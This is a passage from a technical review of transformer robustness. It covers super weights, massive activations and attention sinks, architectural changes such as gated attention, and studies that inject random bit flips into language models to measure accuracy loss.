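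The full sets were large, usually more than half of the layer's 128 dimensions, and the method removes only information that a linear probe can read. In one run, the network still solved the task after probe accuracy had fallen to chance. But the experiments show that when a network survives the loss of one direction, this is no evidence that it can work without the information in that direction.

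### A cushion is not a spare

The amount of self-repair doesn't determine whether a function survives the failure of a part, which is what matters for reliability. Suppose a part adds 1.0 to the margin for the right answer, a counterweight subtracts 0.7, and other routes add 0.5. The margin is 0.8. If the part fails, the counterweight stops subtracting and the margin falls to 0.5, so the network still answers correctly. Without the other routes, the margin would fall from 0.3 to zero, and the network would no longer favor the right answer. Self-repair is 70% in both cases, because losing the part's contribution of 1.0 lowers the margin by only 0.3.

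A counterweight can't restore the 0.3 as a spare would, because after the failure it receives the same signal from the failed part whatever the input. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, a later part then has only the information it gets by other routes. GPT-2 Small has such routes, since several heads can copy a name directly from the sentence. These heads provide real redundancy, and the release of opposition adds to it.

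Counterweights also give limited protection against corruption. In the three models for which Ahmad and colleagues reported the margins, the average answer was still right when the core was reversed (a dose of −1). By a dose of −3, it was wrong for both true and false statements. In Llama-3-8B, changing one neuron was enough to cause this.

Larger models may also compensate less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that copy names in six Pythia models and divided the compensation into released suppression, changes in other parts and normalization. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the margin, compensation slightly more than offset the loss in the smallest model (410 million weights), but the largest (12 billion) still lost about 0.38.

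One reason is that the larger model had less suppression that could weaken after ablation. Heads that suppress the right name lowered the margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. Other heads in the largest model still compensated for the removed ones. In a separate test, the removed heads had contributed 0.85 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues also prevented selected heads from responding, the margin fell by 0.88.

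Rounding the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, gave a similar pattern. About 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, though the share did not rise steadily in between. These results come from a single name-completion task, but they suggest that a large model may not tolerate damage that a small one from the same family does.

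## Training experiments: why function concentrates in a few parts

Ablation can locate a super weight, but it can't explain why training made a model with billions of weights depend on that one. Researchers investigate this by tracing what the weight does in a trained model and by training new models with one factor changed. In most models studied so far, a few large weights in an early down-projection create a massive activation, or spike, at one token. Normalization then gives that token almost the same vector regardless of the text, and many attention heads use it as an attention sink, a place to put attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

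### From a large weight to an attention sink

Sun and colleagues worked out the first step in Llama 2 7B. A feed-forward block multiplies two projections of the same input. At the tokens that spike, the function applied to the gate-projection's output changes almost nothing, so the block's output in channel k (one entry of the residual stream) is approximately

output_k ≈ Σ_i W_ki × (g_i · h) × (u_i · h)

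Here h is the token's normalized vector, g_i and u_i are the i-th rows of the gate- and up-projections, and W_ki is a weight in the down-projection. In the few channels that spike, a single direction s dominates the sum, which reduces to

output_k ≈ λ_k × (s · h)² = λ_k × d × cos²θ

where λ_k is the channel's gain, d is the width of the stream and θ is the angle between h and s. (The paper misprints the last step as λ√d cos θ.) Because of the square, a token whose cosine with s is 0.9 gets an output 324 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.05. Only tokens that point close to s spike.

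The super weights are the large W_ki. Sun and colleagues found that the spiking channels have abnormally large down-projection weights at certain positions i, where g_i and u_i are also nearly parallel, so both factors are large at once. All the spiking channels share nearly the same s, as they would if one inner neuron fed them all. A single neuron would also fit the four super weights of Llama-3.2-1B, which are all in one column. In Llama 2 7B, the amplifier is the fourth of 64 blocks, in the same layer as the super weight that Yu and colleagues found. The blocks after it add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to these channels, so the spike persists until block 62 cancels it.

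The first token spikes reliably because it can attend only to itself. Each attention head therefore applies the same fixed linear transformation to it in every text, and the combined result points toward s. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary item in first position, and at least 98% of the items spiked in each of the seven models. Full stops and line breaks can spike too, since in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

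*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the spike in Qwen3-4B to the feed-forward block of layer 7 and argues that one layer is responsible in every model family. That claim is probably too broad, since *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the spikes in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up in more than one stage.

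Suppose a spiking token's vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 3,000, another is 1,000 and the rest are near 1. Normalization turns the two large entries into about 61 and 20 and the rest into about 0.02. A different token with the same two large entries gets almost the same vector, because the entries that distinguish the two tokens are now close to zero. An attention head computes a key from this vector and compares it with a query from each later token. Since the key hardly varies from text to text, the head can learn to produce queries that match it by default, which makes the token a sink.

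### Breaking the chain in trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the chain in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token only. Normally, that token is an attention sink for 85–100% of heads in the affected layers. After the deletion, it was a sink for none of them, and its vector stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' vectors instead of growing at least a hundredfold.

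In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three largest spike channels at ordinary values throughout the network. Average attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9% in Llama-3-8B. The attention sinks persisted in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, so these older designs must maintain them in another way.

All three models still became much worse at predicting text. The average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama, from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2 and from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia. Llama's perplexity rose from about 25 to over a million. Fixing three random channels instead added at most 0.18 to the loss. Li calls the spike channels a single point of failure in Llama-like models and sees no comparably fragile channel in GPT-2 or Pythia, but these losses contradict the second claim. The first needs qualifying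 too, because Li fixed three channels at once, on only eight passages, and did not test whether fixing one would do similar damage.

GPT-2 kept its sinks and still failed, so the spikes must do something besides creating sinks. In experiments from the 2024 paper *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, setting spikes to zero badly damaged the models, while fixing them at their average value did almost no harm, as Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. The rest of the network needs the value to be there but gets no information about the text from it. In the fault-tree example, a spike is more like the computer's power supply than like one of its processors.

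### How the dependence develops

The channels that take on this role vary with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different seeds. The three channels with the largest activations at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

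The dominant channels emerge early in a training run. In Pythia-410M, the three channels that ended up largest had led since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Many other channels were also large at first but shrank as training went on, and the top three's share of the token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end. McClendon and colleagues could not establish why some large channels stay large and others shrink.

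The three leading channels compensate for one another's removal, at least for a while, much like the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, limits how large the spikes get. McClendon and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the typical size of the sink token's values kept rising, and with it, it fell by 11% even at a constant learning rate. Their explanation of the peak is a balance between two forces. If m is the size of the spike, λ the strength of the decay and c a constant, the push to grow is about c/m and the pull of decay is about λm. The two are equal when

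m = √(c/λ)

so quadrupling the decay should halve the peak. The team inferred the c/m term from the measured peaks, which means that the formula summarizes the data rather than predicting them. The controlled runs also used a model with only 51 million weights. But the direction holds in a much larger one. When Sun and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model without weight decay, its largest spike reached 12,275 instead of 3,818, and perplexity was slightly worse.

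### Why large values help during training

It is odd that a network should grow such values at all, since normalization strips away a vector's size before any block reads it. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the benefit in the backward pass, the stage of training that sends an error signal, the gradient, from the output back toward the input. Let a_ts be the attention that token t pays to token s, and g_t the gradient arriving at token t's attention output. The gradient that returns to token s through the information it supplied is then

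gradient at s = Σ_t a_ts × g_t

If 1,000 later tokens each send half of their attention to the first token, half of their gradients flow back to it, and whatever those gradients have in common adds up 500-fold. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradient at the attention input was typically 10 to 100 times as large as that of other early tokens. But normalization divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the size of the original vector. A huge vector at the first token therefore keeps the accumulated gradient from disturbing earlier layers, with almost no harm to the forward pass.

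To test this, they gave models another way to weaken the same gradient. Their modification shrinks the vectors that heads copy from a token when those vectors are already short, as they are at sinks. In a model with 300 million weights, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the early-token average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the massive activations shrank markedly. The same happened in a control run that changed the gradients but not the forward computation, which is good evidence that gradient pressure contributes to the massive activations.

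This also helps explain why the choice of channel is arbitrary. McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time and found that the gradient depended on the overall size of the token's vector, whichever channel supplied it. The account explains why the vector would be large but not where its growth should stop, which weight decay helps explain.

### What sinks are for

Sun and colleagues trained variants of their seven-billion-weight model from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio below measures how many heads send the first token a disproportionate share of their attention.

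| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalization, inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel, set by the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
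| Fixed gate on each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Trained only on predictions past position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Dynamic Tanh squashes each entry separately, so one large entry can't shrink the others. A gate multiplies the output of attention by a number between 0 and 1.

Spikes and sinks are separable. Extra normalization removes most of the spike and leaves the sinks, while training only on late positions removes most of the sinks and makes the spike ten times larger. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two usually appear together as a by-product of the standard architecture. This is compatible with the Llama 3 8B test, in which deleting the spike removed the sinks, because a trained model depends on the mechanism it learned even if it could have learned another.

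The best-supported explanation for sinks is that they switch heads off. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend to something, and attending to the sink adds almost nothing. If this is right, an explicit off switch should make sinks unnecessary, but only if it can respond to the text. The table supports this, since gates set by the current vector nearly eliminate sinks and fixed gates don't. Sinks may be unavoidable in ordinary attention for some tasks that depend on a trigger, as the title of *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) asserts.

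Another proposal is that sinks guard against over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes all the tokens' vectors alike. This overlaps with the idea that sinks let heads turn off, since a head that is off does no mixing, and *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites a proof that connects the two. But a model trained only on late positions had far fewer sinks, when it should need them the most if the main danger were over-mixing in long texts. Sun and colleagues think sinks mainly let heads that track nearby words ignore distant ones.

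The idea that a spike acts as an implicit bias, a constant the network adds, explains why replacing it with its average is harmless. The constant's purpose is less clear. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outliers let a network shrink the rest of a vector, because raising one channel makes normalization scale down the others. Training failed when they capped every value in the residual stream at 100. When they added gates that could do the scaling instead, the network tolerated a cap of 10.

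Fahradyan and colleagues propose that spikes make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They found spikes in networks without attention, including a simple digit classifier, so attention sinks can't be the only cause. When they zeroed the six largest activations of Pythia-160M, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. This result is harder to interpret because ordinary accuracy also halved, and a network that is already damaged may be easier to disturb.

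### Can the dependence be designed out?

Several released models already include a remedy. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash give attention an explicit learned bias. In the usual form of this bias, each head has a learned number b in the denominator of its attention weights:

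weight_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_i exp(z_i))

where z_j is the head's raw score for token j. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one, so the head no longer needs a token to absorb the remainder. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS has neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations. Some caution is in order when measuring sinks in this model, because many of its layers can see only a local window of text. As *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out, attention to the first token is zero in those layers as soon as it leaves the window, whatever the head would otherwise have done.

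*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites a comparison in which attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with gated attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that in the same comparison, on a model with 15 billion weights, the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their own models, which have about one million weights and may be too small to show it.

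Qiu and colleagues compared the effect on quality in models with two billion weights:

| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 73 | 2.216 |

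Gates reduced the outliers and slightly improved the loss. But with attention gates alone, an activation still reached 2,800, far above the 202 that Sun and colleagues measured, so the size of the benefit depends on the rest of the training setup.

Dynamic Tanh did not hurt performance in Sun and colleagues' experiment but hurt it a great deal in Qiu and colleagues'. The learning rate is a likely reason. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but plain Dynamic Tanh worked only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline, where the problem may not arise.

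Attention residuals change the residual stream itself. In the standard design every earlier output enters the sum with equal weight. With attention residuals, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes them, each layer computes its own weighted average of the earlier outputs:

input to layer l = Σ_i α_li × output_i

The weights α_li sum to one and depend on learned preferences and the current token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a model that uses this design, explains that the outputs are normalized before the weights are computed, so an output can't get a large weight just by being large. In principle, a layer could then give little weight to a spike that the ordinary sum would include in full. But attention sinks arose because attention weights must sum to one, and the same constraint could produce similar sinks across layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines attention residuals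 with gated attention. Rizwan and colleagues note that its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or spikes, so the contribution of attention residuals at that scale is unknown.

The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, also matters. Adam, the usual choice, scales each weight's update separately, and McClendon and colleagues found that without this scaling, the forces sustaining the large channels would be too weak to counteract weight decay. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer and avoided the usual outliers.

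### A smaller outlier can still be a choke point

Most of this research aims to make models easier to compress, and it measures success by a lower peak activation. Reliability requires that the network keep working when any one part fails, which a lower peak doesn't ensure. In Qwen3-Next, for example, Qiu and colleagues found no activation above 38.5 in the residual stream, but channel 1,572 was still larger than all the others at nearly every token.

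Such a channel could be critical if its size determines how much normalization shrinks the other channels. Suppose one entry of a 4,096-entry vector is 64 and the rest are 1. Normalization reduces the rest to 0.71. If the large entry is lost, they rise to 1, so nearly every number the next block receives is 41% too high. Experiments would have to show whether a network could tolerate that.

No published study appears to have trained matched models with and without these redesigns and then repeated the ablations of single weights, neurons or experts on both. The capping experiment is encouraging, because a gated model whose values never exceed 10 can't have learned to rely on a value in the thousands, though it could still rely on a particular weight for some other reason. Wesel found that only one of several mixture-of-experts models stopped writing coherently after losing its suspected critical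 weights, but those models differ in far more than their attention, so the finding doesn't establish whether the redesigns reduce reliance on single parts.

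## Random fault injection: what an average hardware error does

A random hardware error is very unlikely to hit one of a model's few critical weights, so ablating those weights reveals little about a typical error's effect. To measure that effect, researchers flip random bits while a model runs, repeat the test thousands or millions of times, and average the results.

### Soft errors and ways to simulate them

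A soft error can occur when a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Voltage and temperature fluctuations can also flip bits. A flip in a number that the chip uses only once corrupts just that calculation, while a flip in a stored weight corrupts every calculation that uses the weight until it is overwritten. Many memories hold extra check bits, called an error-correcting code, which can repair one flipped bit in a stored word but not two.

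*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which hardware errors can be simulated. The simplest changes a weight or a computed value in the software that runs the network. This is fast but misses errors in anything other than these values. The second level simulates errors in GPU instructions by flipping a bit in a register, a small store that holds an instruction's inputs. Some instructions calculate memory addresses, so a flip can make the program read the wrong data or crash. The most detailed simulations follow the chip's circuits step by step. They run orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and they mostly model old chips because manufacturers keep recent designs secret.

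All these tests assume that a fault has already happened, so they measure a network's accuracy after an error, not how often a device fails. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) set out to quantify this accuracy.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

A floating-point number has a sign bit, several exponent bits and several fraction bits. If E is the stored exponent, the value is

value = ± 2^(E − bias) × (1 + fraction)

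Float16 has five exponent bits and a bias of 15, so it stores 0.5, or 2^−1, with a stored exponent of E = 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Bfloat16 also has 16 bits but uses eight of them for the exponent, with a bias of 127. The same flip in bfloat16 changes E from 126 to 254 and the number to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

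| Bit flipped in 0.5 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.002 | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 | 0.504 |

Only one of a weight's 16 bits can make it enormous when flipped. This happens when the bit is 0, as it is in most weights, because they are much smaller than 1. In weights of magnitude 2 or more, the bit is already 1, so flipping it makes them tiny.

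Integer formats have no exponent. Suppose an 8-bit format stores 0.5 as 64 steps of 1/128. Flipping the top bit gives −64 steps, or −0.5, and no flip can move the value outside the range of −1 to 1.

### Early tests on image networks

Neural networks were once also expected to degrade gracefully under soft errors (transient hardware faults such as bit flips), according to *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025). The original study, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), simulated faults in chips running four image-recognition networks and counted a run as corrupted if the top-ranked class changed. In AlexNet, changing only the number format altered the corruption rate up to 240-fold, and the rate reached 7.19%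 in a format with a needlessly wide range. Faults in high-order bits caused nearly all the corruption, and faults in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet were less harmful because normalization follows those layers. *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) also found that fault tolerance varied by orders of magnitude between models and types of layer.

### One flip in three language models

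Huang and colleagues built a tool called LLMFI and used it to inject faults into Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Gemma-7B, which have between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights. They tested each model on 13 tasks and ran every question ten times in each fault setting. Each run flipped one bit of a float16 number, either in a value the network had just computed (a computation fault) or in a weight (a memory fault).

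The timing of the faults varied too. A language model first processes the prompt, then produces the first output token from the last prompt token's vector, then generates the remaining tokens one by one. The table shows the three models' average accuracy loss in percentage points. ARC (school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) need one-token answers, while HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K need long ones.

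| Task | Intact accuracy | Prompt, computation | Prompt, memory | First token, computation | First token, memory | Later token, computation | Later token, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.3% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval | 42.4% | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

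The average losses of 4.2 and 5.0 points are the largest for any of the 13 tasks. The worst result for a single model was Gemma's on HumanEval, where one flipped bit per run reduced accuracy from 32.2% to 26.9%, or about a sixth fewer problems solved.

When the answer is one token long, computation faults do the most harm while the model is producing that token, because every calculation at that step contributes to the vector that determines the answer. While the model is processing the prompt, the same fault usually affects one of many other tokens. Faults that occur after the answer has been produced don't affect it.

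Memory faults do more harm than computation faults in long answers because the wrong weight also affects every later token. The small losses measured for faults at later tokens may understate the harm. HumanEval answers could run to 512 tokens, and Huang and colleagues point out that the fault may come at an irrelevant position in a shorter answer.

An average loss of one or two points can come mostly from a few very damaging flips. When computation faults occurred during prompt processing, flipping the highest exponent bit cut Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0% to 62.8%, a loss of 21.2 points. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, so it alone should lower the average by 21.2/16, or 1.3 points. The measured average loss was also 1.3 points, which suggests that the other 15 bits together contributed almost nothing. The close match may be partly luck, because accuracies for the other bits range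 from 80.5% to 92.9%, and the top figure is implausibly far above the intact model's accuracy.

Tests with two flips in the same weight fit this explanation. Phi averaged 65.5% accuracy across all 13 tasks when intact, 64.0% after one flip and 61.9% after two. Two flips are twice as likely to include the highest exponent bit, and they lowered accuracy by slightly more than twice as much as one flip.

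The ranking of number formats also fits. Huang and colleagues found that integers recovered best from flips, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 has the same exponent range as bfloat16 but twice as many bits, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the highest exponent bit.

### Where and when a flip does the most harm

Huang and colleagues injected the same kind of computation fault into different transformer blocks while each model was producing its first output token. Faults in the last few blocks reduced accuracy the most. Phi answered 85.2% of ARC questions correctly without faults. Faults in any of its first 29 blocks lowered accuracy to between 81.3% and 82.2%, and faults in the last three lowered it one or two points further, to between 80.2% and 80.4%. The other models showed a similar decline over their last three or four blocks.

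Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction, in which later blocks reduce an error before it reaches the output. An error in one of the last blocks has few later blocks to reduce it.

Differences within a block were larger. In the last block, faults in the down-projection lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7.2 points in Phi, 10.0 in DeepSeek and 10.4 in Gemma. The up- and gate-projections were the most tolerant. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how the projections change a vector's size, since expanding it spreads an error over many numbers while compressing it concentrates the error. Position might explain the result just as well, because the output of the last down-projection goes straight into the residual stream, with only the final normalization and the output layer after it. Testing the same matrices in early blocks would help tell the two explanations apart.

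This result has little to do with super weights, which are also in down-projections but mostly in early layers. The injections corrupted random outputs in the last block, after almost all the layers that depend on the super weights' spikes had run.

The key-value cache was more robust than the weights. It stores the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Flipping a bit in this cache lowered ARC accuracy by only 0.2 points in DeepSeek and 0.8 in Phi. Phi scored 82.5% after faults in layer 8 and 73.3% after faults in layer 9, but both figures would fit a sample of just 120 runs. If the sample was that small, chance could account for much of the gap.

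The damage from a fault also depends on when it occurs in a long answer. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from the 4th token to the 64th. For most of these steps, Phi still reached the right answer nearly every time, but faults at two of them made it fail in up to 10% of runs. The researchers suspect that these two steps produce tokens that the later reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation.

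### Two flips in one weight

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, ran more than 13 million fault injections on models including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. (They are a different team from the Sun and colleagues who traced the spikes in Llama 2.) They assumed that error-correcting codes repair single-bit flips in memory, so they simulated memory faults by flipping two bits in one weight. For computation faults, they flipped one or two bits.

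The average loss was 2.28% of the intact model's score, and the largest was 13.09%, for Qwen on GSM8K with memory faults. These are relative losses, unlike the percentage points that Huang and colleagues report. Models lost an average of 3.2% on text-generation tasks and 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, size had no clear effect.

Memory faults did more damage than computation faults. A wrong weight changes the same entry of the output vector for every token, and the next matrix multiplication spreads the error to all the other entries. A wrong computed value initially affects only one token's vector, and normalization often limits the error.

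The most common wrong outputs on GSM8K were fluent answers with a mistake in the reasoning, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. With memory faults, most of Qwen's wrong outputs instead contained repeated or meaningless tokens. Sun and colleagues found such distortions in 13.28% of outputs under memory faults and about 1% under computation faults. Most of these distortions came from flips in the two highest bits, the sign and the highest exponent bit.

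Two random flips among 16 bits include the highest exponent bit 12.5% of the time, close to both Qwen's loss of 13.09% and the 13.28% of distorted outputs. One would expect this if flipping that bit in almost any weight ruined Qwen's answer, while other flips did very little. In bfloat16, most weights may therefore be single points of failure for this kind of corruption, even though ablating almost any one of them, by setting it to zero, is harmless.

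This is not true of every model and format. Falcon lost only 9.36% on the same task and produced fewer distorted outputs, so some of these flips must have been survivable. Versions of Qwen with 4-bit and 8-bit integer weights kept nearly all their accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

Writing out their reasoning gave the models a chance to recover from computation faults. When Sun and colleagues injected these faults into Qwen and Falcon only while the models were writing out their reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed. The same kinds of fault did more harm when the models had to answer immediately. A computation fault causes one mistake, which the model can still correct in a later step. By contrast, removing super experts damaged reasoning most, because a removed expert is missing at every later step, including any attempt at correction.

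### Mixture-of-experts models and their routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, many faulty weights go unused. Huang and colleagues found that only 20–30% of the experts in Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 41.9 billion weights, were active on ARC and BoolQ. Memory faults during prompt processing lowered its score by 0.7 points on ARC and 1.5 on BoolQ, compared with 1.4 and 2.3 for the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, which has no experts. Computation faults affected the two models about equally.

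Sun and colleagues got a different result for multiple-choice questions. Their mixture-of-experts model was slightly more vulnerable than a comparable model without experts on these questions, but less vulnerable when generating text. Their explanation is that a faulty expert directly affects about a quarter of the prompt's tokens, then attention spreads the error to the other tokens and changes which experts they use in later layers. During generation, most new tokens don't pass through the faulty expert.

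The results may disagree because the models were different. Sun and colleagues tested a model that an individual user had published on Hugging Face, while Phi-3.5-MoE came from Microsoft. The number of flips per weight also differed. Two models are too few to show whether mixture-of-experts models are generally safer.

The router is a plausible choke point, because one wrong score can send a token to the wrong expert. Huang and colleagues warn that a single router error can severely degrade the model, though routers hold less than 0.1% of its weights and so are rarely hit. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on translation by injecting memory faults only into routers. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and at least one output token also changed in 47.4% of those, or about 37% of all runs. Two measures of translation quality fell by only 2.1% and 1.8%, so most of the changed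 translations must have been nearly as good as the originals. Router faults often change the output, but the evidence that they usually ruin it is weak.

### Crashes, changed tokens and wrong answers

Chai and colleagues injected bit flips at the GPU instruction level into six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. A single flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either result, eight flips would do so with probability 1 − 0.783^8, or 85.9%. This nearly matches the observed rate, so on average the flips neither amplified nor cancelled one another's effects.

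Most of these failures were crashes, and more than 90% of the crashes came from identifiable causes such as invalid memory addresses or registers. In a separate set of apparently 18,000 runs with one bit flip each, 200 (1.1%) finished with a changed output and no warning. Of these silent corruptions, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from reading or writing at the wrong address. In one case, a flip in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number changed it from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. Flipping that bit silently corrupted up to 24% of runs, compared with about 1% or less for most other bit positions.

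A rate of 21.7% is compatible with an average loss of 2.28% because the studies count different things. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as corruption and report crashes separately. If the intact model writes "The answer is 12" and the faulty one writes "So the answer is 12", they would count this as corruption, but benchmark accuracy would stay the same. Sun and colleagues compare the final answer with the correct one, so a question the model would get wrong without faults also counts as corrupted. They correct for this by dividing the accuracy with faults by the accuracy without them. Huang and colleagues report the drop in accuracy and don't classify individual runs.

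Results also depend on the test material. Sun and colleagues found GSM8K to be the most vulnerable task, but Chai and colleagues found it to be one of the more robust. Chai and colleagues used only one question or passage per task because instruction-level injection is very slow, so their ranking may reflect those particular texts.

They could, however, test the output layer, which the other two studies left out because they injected faults only inside transformer blocks. It was the most vulnerable component in all six models. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors that reached the output layer's output also changed the text. The share was usually 3–6% for attention and feed-forward blocks and generally below 2% for normalization. The output layer's vulnerability fits its position at the end of the network, where no later component can reduce an error.

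### Removing a layer and corrupting it

Ablation and fault injection give different pictures of which depths matter.

| Depth | Removing a whole layer | Flipping one random bit |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | Perplexity above 10,000 in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B | 3.0–3.9 points lost on ARC in Phi; highest error rate in Llama-3.2-3B |
| Middle layers | Often mild, with exceptions such as OLMo's layer 16 | 3.0–3.9 points lost in Phi; low error rates in Llama-3.2-3B |
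| Last layers | Often worse than in the middle, though MMLU scores may survive | 4.8–5.0 points lost in Phi; low error rates in Llama-3.2-3B |

An early layer can be essential and still tolerate small errors. Removing it takes away its contribution at every token, whereas the fault in the depth test by Huang and colleagues changed one number at the last prompt token. The cache already held correct keys and values for the other tokens, so later attention blocks could still copy correct information from them.

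The size of the error may also matter. Most flips change a number in proportion to its size. Suppose early blocks add values of around 0.1 to the residual stream and late blocks add values of around 1. A flip that doubles a value causes an error of 0.1 in an early block and 1 in a late one. If the blocks in between don't amplify the early error, it is still ten times smaller than the late one when it reaches the final normalization. Having small values doesn't protect early blocks from a flip in the highest exponent bit, which makes those values enormous.

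Llama-3.2-3B doesn't fit this account. Chai and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the errors in its layer 0 changed the output, while the middle and later layers had much lower rates. Their faults could hit any token and sometimes corrupted addresses, and they counted any change in the text, so an early error had more ways to be counted. The rates for individual layers may also be unreliable. They ran 5,000 injections per model, and if 1.1% caused silent corruption, that is about 55 cases, or an average of two for each of the model's 28 layers. GPT2-large had vulnerable layers both at the start and deeper in the network. Huang and colleagues' finding that late blocks are the most vulnerable therefore holds for their test, but not for language models in general.

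### Why random tests miss choke points

Suppose a model with seven billion weights has one super weight, and researchers inject 10,000 faults into randomly chosen weights. The probability that they ever hit the super weight is

10,000 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 1.4 in a million

An even chance of hitting the weight would require almost five billion random injections. Sun and colleagues ran 13 million across all their experiments. Even if all of those had gone into this model's weights, the probability of a hit would have been about 0.2%. A hit could also go unnoticed, because flipping a low-order fraction bit barely changes the weight.

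The super weight would not noticeably change the average either. If corrupting it cut accuracy from 80% to zero, that 80-point loss would occur in one case in seven billion and add about 0.00000001 points to the average loss.

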